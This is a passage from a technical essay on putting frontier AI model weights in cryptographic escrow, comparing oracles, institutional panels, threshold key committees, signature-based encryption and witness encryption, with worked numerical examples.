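The UMA figure could be too low or too high. About $4.6 million worth of tokens changed hands that day, so anyone who tried to buy most of the supply would drive the price far above 20 cents. But an attacker needs only 65% of the staked tokens, and could bribe holders instead of buying their tokens. In June, when a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran depended on UMA's voters, nine of them held half the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

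To meet UMA's condition for weights worth $500 million, the token's market value would have to be about $770 million, 41 times what it was. UMA would also have to know that the weights were at stake, because its documentation says the profit from corruption must be known at all times. UMA calculates that profit by adding up the value of the contracts that rely on the oracle. An escrow contract holds no money, so it would add nothing to the total.

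Training cost is also a rough guide to what an attacker would gain. Epoch AI's estimates of training cost cover hardware and energy but leave out failed experiments and research staff, who made up 29–49% of development costs in an earlier Epoch AI study. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this presumably includes the cost of serving customers. But a competitor that already knows which methods work could repeat the result for much less than the original research cost. Weights also become outdated quickly. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so in two years the largest run would cost about twelve times as much as a $500 million run.

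The key holders encrypt their shares to the beneficiary, so a false release helps only the beneficiary or someone who has already broken into its computers. This rules out most ordinary thieves. The remaining potential attackers are mostly governments, and secret collusion among the key holders might be cheaper for them than corrupting the oracle.

### Why the condition fits states badly

A thief who steals coins wants to make a profit. A government that wants a model for its army or intelligence service doesn't need to profit, and may be willing to pay several times what the weights would sell for. Relying on large deposits for security means assuming that no such attacker exists. If voters believe the government's promise of a conditional bribe, it may not have to pay them at all. Buterin wrote in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), a few weeks after describing the conditional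 bribe, that many systems of this kind can withstand attackers up to a certain size, but a large enough attacker can still exploit them.

Governments can also threaten reporters, and the cost of doing so depends little on the size of the deposit. A reporter who has staked $1 million will probably give it up to stay out of prison. Doubling the deposit would double the price of a bribe without making an arrest more expensive.

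A state may also want to prevent a true report. If the developer's government has ordered the cutoff, it will want the contract to keep showing "closed". With 31 reporters and a threshold of 21, a false report requires 21 of them, but 11 can block a true one. Silence is also harder to punish than a lie, since a reporter can say the evidence was unclear. If an escrow copied Chainlink's penalty for missing reports, 11 silent reporters would lose about $57,000 in total. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts for bribing the validators that run Ethereum, including one that pays them to leave. The optimal bribe was 9.23 ETH per validator, or about $34,000. The price for an escrow's reporters would be different, but a similar contract could pay them to resign before a cutoff.

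UMA's formula doesn't capture this kind of attack, because it measures profit by the collateral that a false answer would put at risk, whereas a government that blocks a release gains by keeping the weights in escrow. The condition is still worth checking, because an oracle that fails it is vulnerable to private criminals as well as states. But passing it is weak evidence that the oracle would withstand a government.

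### Named institutions instead of stakers

The best response is probably to replace anonymous stakers with institutions that have something other than staked money to lose. The fifteen-member panel could include audit firms, universities, arbitration bodies and standards institutes from at least five countries. Each would sign under its own name and be contractually required to examine the evidence and give a reasoned answer by a deadline.

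This changes the incentive that makes conditional bribery work. Anonymous voters are safe as long as they side with the majority, but a court or a client can hold an institution responsible for a false statement even if fourteen others signed it. The attacker would therefore have to pay the bribes even if the attack succeeded. As an invented example, suppose a false signature would cost each institution $50 million in damages and lost clients, with a 50% chance of exposure. Each would want at least $25 million, so the twelve signatures needed for a release would cost $300 million. That is below $500 million, so the size of the bribes alone would not protect the weights. But the attacker also has to make twelve offers without anyone reporting it. If each institution had a 20% chance of going to the police or the press, the chance that all twelve stayed quiet would be about 7%.

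The total value of UMA's token has fallen to $18.9 million, which may well be less than the reputation of one large audit firm is worth. This weakens a reasonable argument against relying on individual reporters. A reply in the forum thread *A not-quite-cryptoeconomic decentralized oracle* points out that such reporters typically risk only a small deposit for a small offence, whereas a system like UMA's puts the value of the entire token at stake.

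Coercion is a more serious problem, because named institutions have offices, licences and staff that a government can reach. Their legal duties don't help much if courts order four of them not to sign. The rule that no government may have jurisdiction over more than three members is meant to prevent this, but a government can also influence members outside its jurisdiction. For example, a Swiss audit firm that earns half its income from American clients has good reason to do what the US government asks. The people choosing the panel should probably check where each member earns its income as well as where it is registered.

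A panel also gives up much of what attracted people to blockchains. Outsiders can't join it by putting down a deposit, and nobody can claim that code determined the verdict. The blockchain then serves mainly as a public record that is hard for a government to delete. Everyone sees the same verdict with the same date, so the panel can't tell the beneficiary one thing and the key holders another. A signed statement copied to a few dozen websites in different countries would provide most of these benefits. The key holders can check the signatures themselves, so they could act on a verdict sent by email.

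## Committees that release the key, and signatures that serve as the key

Once twelve of the fifteen panel members have signed a verdict, a committee of key holders usually checks it, and each holder supplies part of the decryption key. Cryptographers have also developed a form of encryption in which the panel's signatures serve as the key, so no key holders are needed.

### How a committee releases a key

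In the example escrow, the key holders send their shares to the beneficiary, which rebuilds the whole key. This works if the committee guards a single secret. But a committee that uses one shared key for hundreds of customers can't give its shares away, so each member returns a partial decryption instead.

This requires arithmetic in which anyone can calculate g^s from s but nobody can feasibly recover s from g^s. Real systems use enormous numbers, but small ones show the steps. In this example, g is 2, and calculations with g keep only the remainder after division by 23. The committee's secret is 7, as in the earlier secret-sharing example, and its three members hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, any two of which determine the secret.

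1. **Setup.** The members publish 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13, as the committee's public key.
2. **Deposit.** The developer picks a random number, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. It also calculates 13³, which leaves 12, and uses the 12 as a mask to hide the file key. Then it deletes the 3 and the 12.
3. **Request.** The beneficiary sends the 8 to the committee and asks for the mask.
4. **Check.** Each member reads the escrow contract to confirm that it shows "open" and names this beneficiary.
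5. **Partial decryption.** The first member raises 8 to the power of its share, 10, which leaves 3. The second member calculates 8², which leaves 18. Each encrypts its result to the beneficiary's public key.
6. **Combination.** For these two members, twice the first share minus the second gives the secret: 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7 after division by 11. With powers, doubling becomes squaring and subtraction becomes division, so the beneficiary calculates 3²/18. Modulo 23 the answer is 12, because 18 × 12 = 216, which leaves 9. The 12 is the mask.

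The members still have their shares, and the 12 is useless for any other deposit. In practice, the members usually generate the shared key together from random numbers that each contributes, so nobody ever knows the 7.

The check in step 4 is only as reliable as the blockchain data each member reads. A member that reads this data through someone else's server is as exposed as KelpDAO's verifier was. Members should therefore run their own copies of the blockchain software, preferably not all with the same cloud company.

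Members can also be tricked into releasing a key before the developer's condition is met. An attacker could copy a deposit's encrypted shares into a new deposit whose condition is already true, such as "the year is 2026 or later". The members would see a valid request and hand over the developer's key. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* prevents this by putting the depositor's identity inside each encrypted message, where the attacker can't change it. *Cassiopeia*, a 2023 design by Saereesitthipitak and Zindros, instead requires the depositor to prove that it knows the secret and intends it for this particular condition.

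In *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain*, the committee consists of whoever produced the most recent blocks, and a party that produced a tenth of them gets a tenth of the shares. The design is secure as long as honest parties produced more than half of those blocks. This seems a poor choice for frontier weights, because nobody knows in advance who will hold the shares, and one large operator could hold many of them.

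Committees are fast enough for this use. With a simulated blockchain, a committee of 64 took about 1.2 seconds to store a secret, hand it over once and release it. The time grows in proportion to the committee's size, and the paper extrapolates to 3.0 seconds for a release by 1,000 members.

One of the applications in those tests was a dead-man's switch, which releases a secret if its owner fails to post a signed message for a set time. A switch like this could replace the oracle. It could release the key to the weights if the developer went 60 days without confirming that the beneficiary still had access. But a government that orders a cutoff can also order the developer to keep posting confirmations. If the beneficiary had to post them instead, it could get the key by staying silent, even if it still had access.

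### Replacing members

When key holders drop out, the old committee has to pass the secret to the new one without anyone reconstructing it during the transfer. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* does this by giving both committees shares of the same random number.

Suppose the secret is still 7, the random number is 6, and arithmetic is modulo 11. Each old member adds its share of the random number to its share of the secret and publishes the sum. Together the sums reveal 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Outsiders learn nothing about the secret from the 2, because the random number could have been anything. The new members' shares of the random number come from the line 6 + 4x and are 10, 3 and 7. Each new member subtracts its share from 2, which gives the new shares of the secret: 3, 10 and 6.

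The new shares lie on a different line that also passes through 7 at x = 0, so combining an old share with a new one doesn't recover the secret. For instance, the old share (1, 10) and the new share (2, 10) lie on a flat line that gives 10 instead of 7. A thief who steals one share before the hand-off and another afterwards learns nothing about the secret.

All this depends on the old members deleting their shares, and nobody can verify that they did. If enough of them kept copies, they can still rebuild the secret years later. An escrow that replaced its whole committee every two years would have had five committees after a decade, and any one of them might be able to leak the key. The hand-off also cannot change the file key, because the beneficiary already has the encrypted file. It is probably best to refresh the shares often but replace members only when necessary.

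### Paying the holders

A holder who has kept a share for eight years may not bother to respond when the request comes. In the scheme of Saereesitthipitak and Zindros, the depositor pays a fee in advance, and each holder who submits a correct share on time receives an equal part of it. Each holder also puts up collateral. If too few shares arrive to rebuild the secret, the contract takes an agreed sum from the absent holders' collateral to compensate the depositor.

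For frontier weights this would be very expensive. With *n* holders, a threshold of *t*, a fee *f* and compensation *a*, each holder has to lock up *b* = *a*/(*n* − *t* + 1) − *f*/*n*. The locked money earns nothing, so holders who could earn annual interest *i* elsewhere break even over *d* years when *f*/*n* = *b*((1 + *i*)^*d* − 1). For nine holders, a threshold of six, compensation of $500 million and interest of 4%, the fee is $43 million for one year or $365 million for ten, payable upfront.

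Paying the compensation to the depositor would also be a serious mistake in an escrow, where the depositor is the developer. If the developer persuaded four holders to stay silent, the contract would take $500 million from them in collateral and lost fees and pay it to the developer. The developer could then quietly return the money to them, having blocked the release at no cost. If the compensation went to the beneficiary instead, the developer would have to cover the holders' losses with its own money.

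Two other features of the scheme would need changing. It requires a maximum lifespan for each secret, after which the holders release it even if the condition was never met. For weights, the only acceptable option is the paper's alternative of destroying the shares when the lifespan ends, though again nobody can verify the destruction. The holders also publish their decrypted shares on the blockchain, so anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could open it, whereas an escrow must deliver the shares only to the beneficiary.

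Saereesitthipitak and Zindros implemented the version without payments. A deposit needed more computation than Ethereum allowed in one block if the committee had more than 56 members, so a committee of nine is within the limit.

### Committees in operation

Companies already run committees of this kind, mostly to control access to ordinary data. One example is Seal, a service that Mysten Labs built on the blockchain Sui. Each application has rules on the blockchain for who may decrypt its data and when, and key servers hand out keys according to those rules. Sui's *Seal pricing* describes a production committee of eight operators with a threshold of five. The committee is fairly new. Ruby Nodes (2026), one of the eight, announced on 18 June that it was part of the first such committee.

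Any five of the eight operators could together leak a key, and any four could block its release. But Mysten Labs also runs the aggregator, the server that handles customers' requests to the committee, and issues the credentials for using it. Its *Seal Terms of Service* (2026) require users to declare that they are not residents or citizens of certain places. Mysten Labs could therefore turn away a foreign government even if all eight operators were willing to help. Seal also lets customers choose their own combination of independent key servers, which would suit an escrow better.

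TACo, a service of the Threshold Network, uses larger groups. According to Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Disclosure (Provider Answers)*, at least 30 node operators serve each application. By February 2024, 439 Ethereum addresses had at some point staked tokens to take part, but one operator may control several addresses. Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Model Foundation* acknowledges that the way the network selects a group affects how well the group resists collusion. An escrow could avoid most of this uncertainty by naming its committee members.

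The Internet Computer is a blockchain whose own nodes act as the committee, generating keys for its smart contracts. Internet Computer's *VetKeys* explains that a quorum of nodes derives a key from the contract's identity and a label, such as "escrow 17", and encrypts it to the recipient before it leaves the nodes. The same label always produces the same key, so nobody has to store it. The contract can withhold the key until a condition is met. The production version runs on a group of 34 nodes. Because the same network runs the contract and holds the key shares, the nodes holding the shares don't have to follow a separate blockchain, but an attacker who controlled enough of the network could falsify the record and take the key.

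For an escrow, the choice of operators matters more than the choice of software. The developer and the beneficiary could choose nine institutions and run similar software with them.

### A signature that works as a key

Signature-based witness encryption hides a secret so that a particular signer's signature on a particular message reveals it. It is a form of witness encryption limited to a single kind of statement, and it has been practical for years.

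The method uses BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. A signer has a secret number *s* and publishes g^s. To sign a message *m*, the signer converts it into a group element H(m) with a public hash function and raises that to the power *s*, so the signature is H(m)^s. Encryption also needs a pairing, a function *e* that takes two group elements and multiplies their exponents:

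e(a^x, b^y) = e(a, b)^(xy)

Suppose the message is "event E occurred". The developer picks a random number *r*, publishes g^r, and hides the file key with the mask

K = e(H(m), g^s)^r.

For this the developer needs only the signer's public key, so the signer doesn't have to do anything or even know about the deposit. Once the signer has signed the message, the beneficiary puts the signature and g^r into the pairing:

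e(H(m)^s, g^r) = e(H(m), g)^(sr) = e(H(m), g^s)^r = K.

With *s* = 3 and *r* = 5, for instance, the developer uses *r* to compute e(H(m), g)^15, and the beneficiary uses the signature to compute the same value. Anyone with neither would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

Madathil, Thyagarajan and colleagues observe in *Cryptographic Oracle-Based Conditional Payments* that this is a new use of an older encryption scheme. In 2001, Boneh and Franklin published a way to encrypt a message to a person's name, with H(name)^s as the decryption key. That key has the same form as a BLS signature on the name.

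For a panel, the developer first splits the file key into fifteen shares with a threshold of twelve, then encrypts each share to a different member's signature on the same sentence. Any twelve signatures decrypt enough shares to rebuild the key. Because the panel's signatures unlock the key directly, the escrow no longer needs a blockchain or a separate committee.

### Measured costs

Döttling, Hanzlik and colleagues (2022) built such a scheme in *McFly* for the committees that approve a blockchain's blocks, mainly to encrypt messages so that they can't be read until a future date. They measured its performance on an ordinary laptop with a 381-bit message, long enough to hold a 256-bit file key.

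| Signers | Encryption | Decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.8 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| 2,000 | 58 seconds | 218 seconds |

A panel of fifteen should take far less time than either.

Madathil and colleagues designed their 2023 scheme for payments that depend on a real-world event. Alice encrypts her signature on a payment to Bob, and Bob can decrypt it only if enough oracles sign a statement that the event happened. With four of seven oracles and 1,024 possible outcomes, the computation took under 25 seconds and Alice and Bob exchanged less than 2.3 megabytes. With 32,768 outcomes, it took under 150 seconds and 15 megabytes. An escrow should need less time and data, since it has perhaps two or three outcomes.

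The oracles choose their keys independently and don't have to coordinate. Discreet log contracts, an earlier method from the Bitcoin community, need a separate encrypted value for every possible group of signers, which means 455 values for 12 of 15 signers and more than 44 million for 21 of 31. The work in the newer scheme grows only in proportion to the number of signers.

Most of the work goes into proving to Bob that the encrypted value is the right one. A beneficiary needs the same proof, since a developer could encrypt a random number instead of the file key and nobody would find out until the cutoff. In a basic version of the proof, Alice encrypts, say, 40 random numbers. Bob picks 20 of them, and Alice shows how she encrypted those. For each of the other 20, she gives Bob the sum of the random number and the secret. Once the oracles sign, Bob can decrypt these 20 numbers, and he needs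 only one correct number to subtract from its sum and get the secret. To cheat, Alice would have to guess exactly which 20 Bob would pick, and her chance of that is about 1 in 138 billion.

This convinces Bob because he can check the result against public values that belong to the payment. In an escrow, the same proof would show the beneficiary that it will get a particular number, but not that the number decrypts the file or that the file contains a working model. So an inspector whom both sides trust would still have to watch the developer encrypt the weights.

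### Running an escrow on signatures

The panel members have to sign the exact sentence the developer used for encryption. Changing even a comma gives a different H(m), and the signature then won't decrypt the weights. The members should therefore write their reasons in a separate document and sign the agreed sentence only at the end. They also can't use that sentence in the yearly rehearsal, because twelve signatures on it would decrypt the real weights. Each member should keep a signing key for this purpose alone, so that nobody can get a valid signature by tricking the member's ordinary signing software into approving the sentence.

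Once the panel publishes a signature, anyone who has the ciphertext can use it to decrypt the file key. To limit the release to the beneficiary, the developer can first encrypt the file key to the beneficiary's public key and then encrypt the result to the panel's signatures. The panel's signed verdict then removes the outer layer, and only the beneficiary's private key can remove the inner one. If the beneficiary loses that private key before then, it can't decrypt the file key even with the verdict.

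A contract can impose a waiting period or a pause on honest key holders, but when signatures serve as the key, the beneficiary can decrypt as soon as it has twelve, even if they arrived by private email. Any waiting therefore has to happen before the members sign, and a member who realises an hour later that the evidence was forged can't take the signature back.

Replacing signers is the worst practical problem. The ciphertext depends on the fifteen public keys that the developer used, and if four members lose their private keys, no one can ever open it. A member that closes could pass its private key to a successor, although the old member might keep a copy. A member could also split its key into shares across several machines and renew the shares regularly, which leaves the public key unchanged. The Internet Computer's system works similarly, since each key it derives is a BLS signature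 made jointly by a group of nodes. The developer could also encrypt the file key again for a new panel, but it may not want to cooperate during a dispute, and the old panel's signatures would still open the old ciphertext.

### Who can leak and who can block

Neither design prevents the people who run it from secretly helping someone unlock the file. Key holders can combine their shares, and panel members can sign the sentence that unlocks the file and send their signatures to the beneficiary. At best, the signatures would be evidence, because anyone who later found them could prove who had signed. But careful members can avoid leaving that evidence by decrypting their own shares of the file key and handing over only the results.

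With nine key holders and a threshold of five, it takes five to leak the key and five to block its release. Raising the threshold to seven means it takes seven to leak the key and only three to block its release. Saereesitthipitak and Zindros favour a threshold of about half, which is right if a leak and a blocked release are equally bad. For weights, a leak is usually worse because it is permanent.

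A hypothetical example shows the downside of a higher threshold. Suppose each holder, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of being willing to leak at some point and a 20% chance of being unable or unwilling to respond when needed.

| Threshold | Chance of a leak | Chance of a blocked release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 18 of 27 | negligible | 3% |

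On these numbers, raising the threshold from five to seven makes a leak about 300 times less likely, but a quarter of justified releases fail. Tripling the committee while keeping the two-thirds threshold does better than either. These results depend heavily on the assumption that holders act independently. If three of nine holders are under one government, that government can block a seven-of-nine release by itself. A committee of 27 from four countries may be no harder to coerce than a committee of nine from nine countries.

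### Tracing a leak

*Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* mentions traitor-identifying secret sharing as a topic for future work. The toy example shows the basic difficulty. A leaked share such as (2, 2) identifies the second holder, but a buyer wants the secret and has no reason to publish shares. The secret is 7 whether the first and second holders combined their shares or the second and third did, so the rebuilt key doesn't show who rebuilt it.

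Tracing can therefore work only if investigators obtain the shares themselves or a program that contains them. They might manage this if a criminal openly offered to buy shares from holders. An intelligence service that used the key once, inside its own network, would leave them little to examine.

If the developer created all the shares, a leaked share does not prove that its holder leaked it, because the developer could have leaked it and blamed the holder. Holders would be right to refuse liability on those terms. If the key is instead generated jointly, so that the developer never sees the shares, holders can no longer blame the developer for a leak.

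### Penalties for collusion

Saereesitthipitak and Zindros concede that fines can't protect secrecy, because holders can pass on information outside the blockchain, where the contract can't detect it. They leave incentives against leaks to later work.

The contract could reward informers. It would store a fingerprint of each holder's share, and anyone who proved before an official release that they knew the fourth holder's share would receive part of that holder's deposit. Conspirators would then take a risk by showing each other their shares, because any of them could report the others. The proof should not reveal the share, since that would help leak the key.

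The rule would catch careless conspirators, but competent ones could combine their shares using secure computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Deposits are also as weak a protection against governments here as they are with an oracle's reporters. Penalties are worth including mainly because they give honest employees of a dishonest institution a reason to speak up.

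### Secure hardware

Each holder could keep its share inside an isolated area of a processor, like the one Town Crier uses to read websites. A program there would release the share only after checking that the contract shows "open", so the holder could not read its own share or send it early. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* suggests that trusted hardware might also let a holder prove to others that its machine had deleted an old share after a hand-off.

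This works less well against the holder than it sounds. In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current processors from the leading makers. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their processors will withstand that kind of attack. In an escrow, the person with physical access is the holder itself, or the police who have seized its machine, rather than the vetted technician who would normally have it in a data centre.

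The hardware also receives all its outside information through a network connection that the holder controls, so the holder could give it a false copy of the blockchain in which the contract has opened. The program should therefore check the panel's twelve signatures itself instead of relying on a recorded status, because no holder can forge them. A pause is harder to enforce, because the holder can withhold the message that announces it.

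Secure hardware is still useful against burglars who break in over the internet, and they may be the most likely attackers. The holders should use chips from different makers. If three makers each supplied three of the nine holders, a flaw in one maker's chips would expose three shares, half of the threshold of six. If that maker then disabled its chips, the remaining six holders could still release the key, provided that all of them responded. (Banks use sealed modules that erase their keys when someone opens the case. These are better protected against tampering, but many run only a few fixed operations and couldn't check an escrow's conditions.)

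### Requiring both a committee and signatures

The remedies so far mostly deter or delay an early leak, so it makes sense to also make a leak require more institutions. The developer can split the file key into two halves, both needed to decrypt the file, then encrypt one half to the panel's signatures and give the other to the key holders.

| Arrangement | Needed for an early leak | Enough to block a release |
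|---|---|---|
| Key holders alone, after a panel verdict | 6 holders | 4 panel members or 4 holders |
| Panel signatures alone | 12 panel members | 4 panel members |
| One half of the key each | 12 panel members and 6 holders | 4 panel members or 4 holders |

Compared with the ordinary arrangement, using signatures alone as the key raises the number needed for an early leak from six to twelve and removes one of the two groups that could block a release. Splitting the key gives the most protection against a leak and makes a release no easier to block than under the ordinary arrangement. It also restores the waiting period and the pause, because honest holders can withhold their half after the panel has signed.

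The two bodies should not share members, and ideally not owners or suppliers either. If the developer worries more about leaks than the beneficiary worries about delay, as seems likely for a frontier model, splitting the key is probably the best of the three options. But if four panel members lose their signing keys, the holders can't make up for the loss, so the developer would have to re-encrypt the panel's half whenever the panel changed. The escrow contract should require the developer to do this while relations are still good.

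## Witness encryption: encrypting to a statement instead of a key

If a panel and a committee each hold part of the file key, these institutions could still open the weights early or keep them locked. Witness encryption needs neither body. The developer encrypts the key to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the key. Until late 2026 nobody could use this for general statements, because every known scheme was insecure, unproved or far too large.

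### What the definition guarantees

Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters introduced witness encryption in 2013. It lets someone encrypt a message to a statement without knowing whether the statement is true. Anyone who has the ciphertext and a witness, which is a proof of the statement, can decrypt the message. The statement can be any NP statement, meaning one whose proof a computer can check quickly. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* gives as examples of witnesses the solution to a newspaper's sudoku and a bug in a program whose makers believe it has none.

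The 2013 definition requires correctness and hiding. Correctness means that a valid witness decrypts the message, except with negligible probability. Hiding means that if the statement is false, nobody can tell the encryptions of two different messages apart.

Neither demand covers a true statement whose witness nobody has found yet. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups*, state that a true statement need not hide the message from someone without a witness. This matters for an escrow whose statement is "some number passes as the panel's signature on this sentence". That number exists before anyone has signed, just as a safe's combination exists before anyone has guessed it. The statement is therefore true on the day of the deposit, so a scheme could meet the 2013 definition while letting anyone read the key at once.

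Goldwasser and four colleagues closed this gap later in 2013 with extractable security. Suppose someone encrypts one of two known messages, chosen by coin toss, and an adversary guesses which it was. In an extractable scheme, if the adversary is right noticeably more than half the time, another program, the extractor, can obtain a witness from the adversary's computation. Learning even one bit about the message is therefore as hard as finding a witness.

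There is reason to doubt that any scheme can achieve this against every adversary. *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, 2026), which presents the first practical scheme, recounts the counterexample. Someone with a witness could build it into a decryption program and obfuscate the program, which means scrambling it so that it still runs but nobody can see how it works. An adversary given this program could read the message, but no extractor could recover the witness. This limitation is probably acceptable for an escrow, since whoever wrote the program had a witness and could have decrypted the key anyway.

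### A decade of broken candidates

The 2013 scheme needed multilinear maps, which extend the pairing used in signature-based encryption from multiplying two hidden numbers to multiplying many. Cryptographers proposed several such maps and broke a number of them in 2015 and 2016, although one team implemented a scheme of this kind for sudoku puzzles.

Obfuscation was safer in theory. The developer writes a program that contains the message and prints it when given a valid witness, then obfuscates the program. Cryptographers have known how to do this under well-studied assumptions since 2021, but it requires far more computation than any real computer can handle. Extractable security was even harder to achieve, and *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* noted in 2022 that it typically required a stronger form of obfuscation that needs even more computation.

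Other candidates used lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where short vectors are hard to find. Many of these schemes rested on assumptions that cryptographers invented for the purpose, and counterexamples later showed that some of the assumptions were false. Hair and Sahai point out that the counterexamples do not break the schemes. Still, the counterexamples leave little reason to trust the schemes with anything valuable.

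Affine determinant programs, proposed in 2020, looked closer to practical use. The ciphertext is a set of public matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) that combine differently depending on whether a witness is valid. In February 2026, Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues adapted the approach to the arithmetic of modern proof systems in *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs*. They estimated that ciphertexts would take up hundreds of terabytes, and believed their scheme was the most efficient for general statements.

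Six months later, in August, *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) showed how to break both versions for sparse circuits, the kind one would normally use. Three of the four attackers had helped to design the February scheme. The attack multiplies pairs of public matrices in both orders and subtracts one product from the other. The results have far more structure than expected, which lets ordinary linear algebra recover the message without a witness. In the same month, *Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs* (Jo, 2026) presented another fast attack on the 2020 version. One of the designers has since proposed a patch, which again rests on heuristic arguments.

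A break like this could leak escrowed weights early without any institution's involvement. If a developer had used the February scheme, the beneficiary would have held the ciphertext and could have decrypted it in August, even if no cutoff had occurred. The developer could not have recalled that copy or re-encrypted it with a stronger scheme. The contents of an encrypted web connection often need to stay secret for only days, but an escrow might need to last a decade.

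### Turning a statement into a table

The construction that Hair and Sahai published in September 2026 also hides the message behind matrices, but it comes with a proof. A small example from Tse and colleagues shows the idea. There are three unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1, and two equations:

- *w*₁*w*₃ = 1
- *w*₂(*w*₁ + *w*₃) = 0

The only solution, and so the only witness, is *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0, *w*₃ = 1. With a constant *w*₀ = 1 in front, it becomes the list (1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the list by every other entry gives a square table:

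| | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *w*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *w*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *w*₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is either (1, 1, 0, 1) or all zeros. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding, so this table has rank one.

The equations become tests on the table's entries. If W₁₃ is the entry in row 1 and column 3, counting from 0, then *w*₁*w*₃ = 1 becomes W₁₃ = W₀₀, and the other equation becomes W₂₁ + W₂₃ = 0. An unknown that is 0 or 1 equals its own square, which gives W₁₁ = W₀₁ and similar tests for the other two unknowns. All these tests only add and scale entries, which is possible while the numbers stay hidden.

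Now change the second equation to *w*₂(*w*₁ + *w*₃) = 1. The first equation still forces *w*₁ and *w*₃ to be 1, so *w*₂ would have to be ½, and there is no witness. But some tables still pass the tests. The list (1, 1, 0, 1) makes the left side of the new equation 0, which is 1 too low, and (1, 1, 1, 1) makes it 2, which is 1 too high. The average of their two tables gets it exactly right:

| | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
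|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₀ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| *w*₁ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| *w*₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| *w*₃ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Here W₂₁ + W₂₃ = ½ + ½ = 1, as the new test requires. Tse and colleagues call a table like this a cheat, because it passes every test without coming from a witness. Its third row is not a multiple of the others, so its rank is two. No cheat has rank one. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of a single row, and the tests force each entry in that row to be either 0 or equal to the first entry, which makes the row a witness. A false statement has no witness, so every table that passes its tests has rank two or more.

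### Encrypting to a gap in rank

Hair and Sahai use this difference to encrypt a single bit. As in the committee's arithmetic, publishing g^v hides the number v. Anyone can still add hidden numbers, because g^a × g^b = g^(a+b), and multiply a hidden number by a known one.

The developer picks a large random number *y* for each row and a small whole number *r* for each column. It publishes the *y*s in hidden form, along with hidden values that let anyone calculate the sum of all the products *y*ᵢWᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ, but only for tables that pass the tests. For a witness's table, this sum splits into two factors, (Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ) × (Σ*w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ). The decryptor can compute the first factor in hidden form. The second is a small whole number, so the decryptor tries each possible value until the product matches the sum. If none matches, the developer published random values instead, which encodes the opposite bit.

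With a cheat of rank two, the sum contains two such products with two unknown whole numbers. The attacker has to guess both numbers correctly at the same time, because getting only one right looks the same as getting both wrong. At rank ten, the attacker has to guess ten numbers together.

Most of the construction serves to make the rank of every cheat large. Hair and Sahai stack many copies of the table, each multiplied by a different formula in the unknowns, so that errors that cancel in one copy don't cancel in another. If the statement is false, every surviving matrix then has rank at least (log *m*)^c, where *m* is the matrix size and *c* is any constant chosen beforehand.

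OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, found the main results. Hair and Sahai had spent several months trying without success to base witness encryption on other hard problems before they asked Codex about MinRank, the problem of finding a low-rank matrix in a given family. Codex did not find a way to use MinRank directly, but it proposed a variant that it could prove hard and build encryption on. It also supplied all the major proof ideas and a draft of the paper.

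Hair and Sahai proved that their scheme hides the message when the statement is false, which is not enough for an escrow. According to Tse and colleagues, Matteo Campanelli later proved extractable security for the construction in the paper's first version, without changing its efficiency. Tse and colleagues calculate that the basic construction needs at least 1.1 × 10¹¹ GiB to encrypt a 100-bit key, about the size of 118 million one-terabyte models. This estimate favors the scheme, because it assumes faster algorithms and smaller parameters than Hair and Sahai's theorems allow. It might also be possible to pack the whole key into one or two ciphertexts instead of a hundred, but that would still take more than a billion GiB.

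### How Praxis shrinks the ciphertext

Praxis (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, November 2026) starts from the same gap in rank. Hair and Sahai keep the secret whole numbers small and make an attacker guess many of them. With Praxis, the attacker has to guess only four, but each is chosen from a range of about 1.7 quadrillion. This makes the ciphertext much smaller but the honest decryptor's search longer.

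A standard shortcut makes the search manageable. To find an unknown number below a million, the decryptor stores the first thousand multiples of the base, then goes through the rest in jumps of a thousand until it reaches a stored value. This takes about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

Praxis gives each pair of unknowns one cell of a hidden table. The cells combine the row and column secrets with a random mask made from the tests, and the top-left cell also contains the key. For the true version of the small example, Tse and colleagues use row secrets 22, 2, 16 and 46, column secrets 8, 9, 3 and 4, and the key 13. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

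The decryptor uses the witness (1, 1, 0, 1) to choose which cells to add up. The mask cancels because the witness passes every test, so the sum is the key plus the product of two smaller sums: 13 + (22 + 2 + 46) × (8 + 9 + 4) = 13 + 70 × 21, which leaves 69. The decryptor has the 69 and the 70 in hidden form but does not know the 21.

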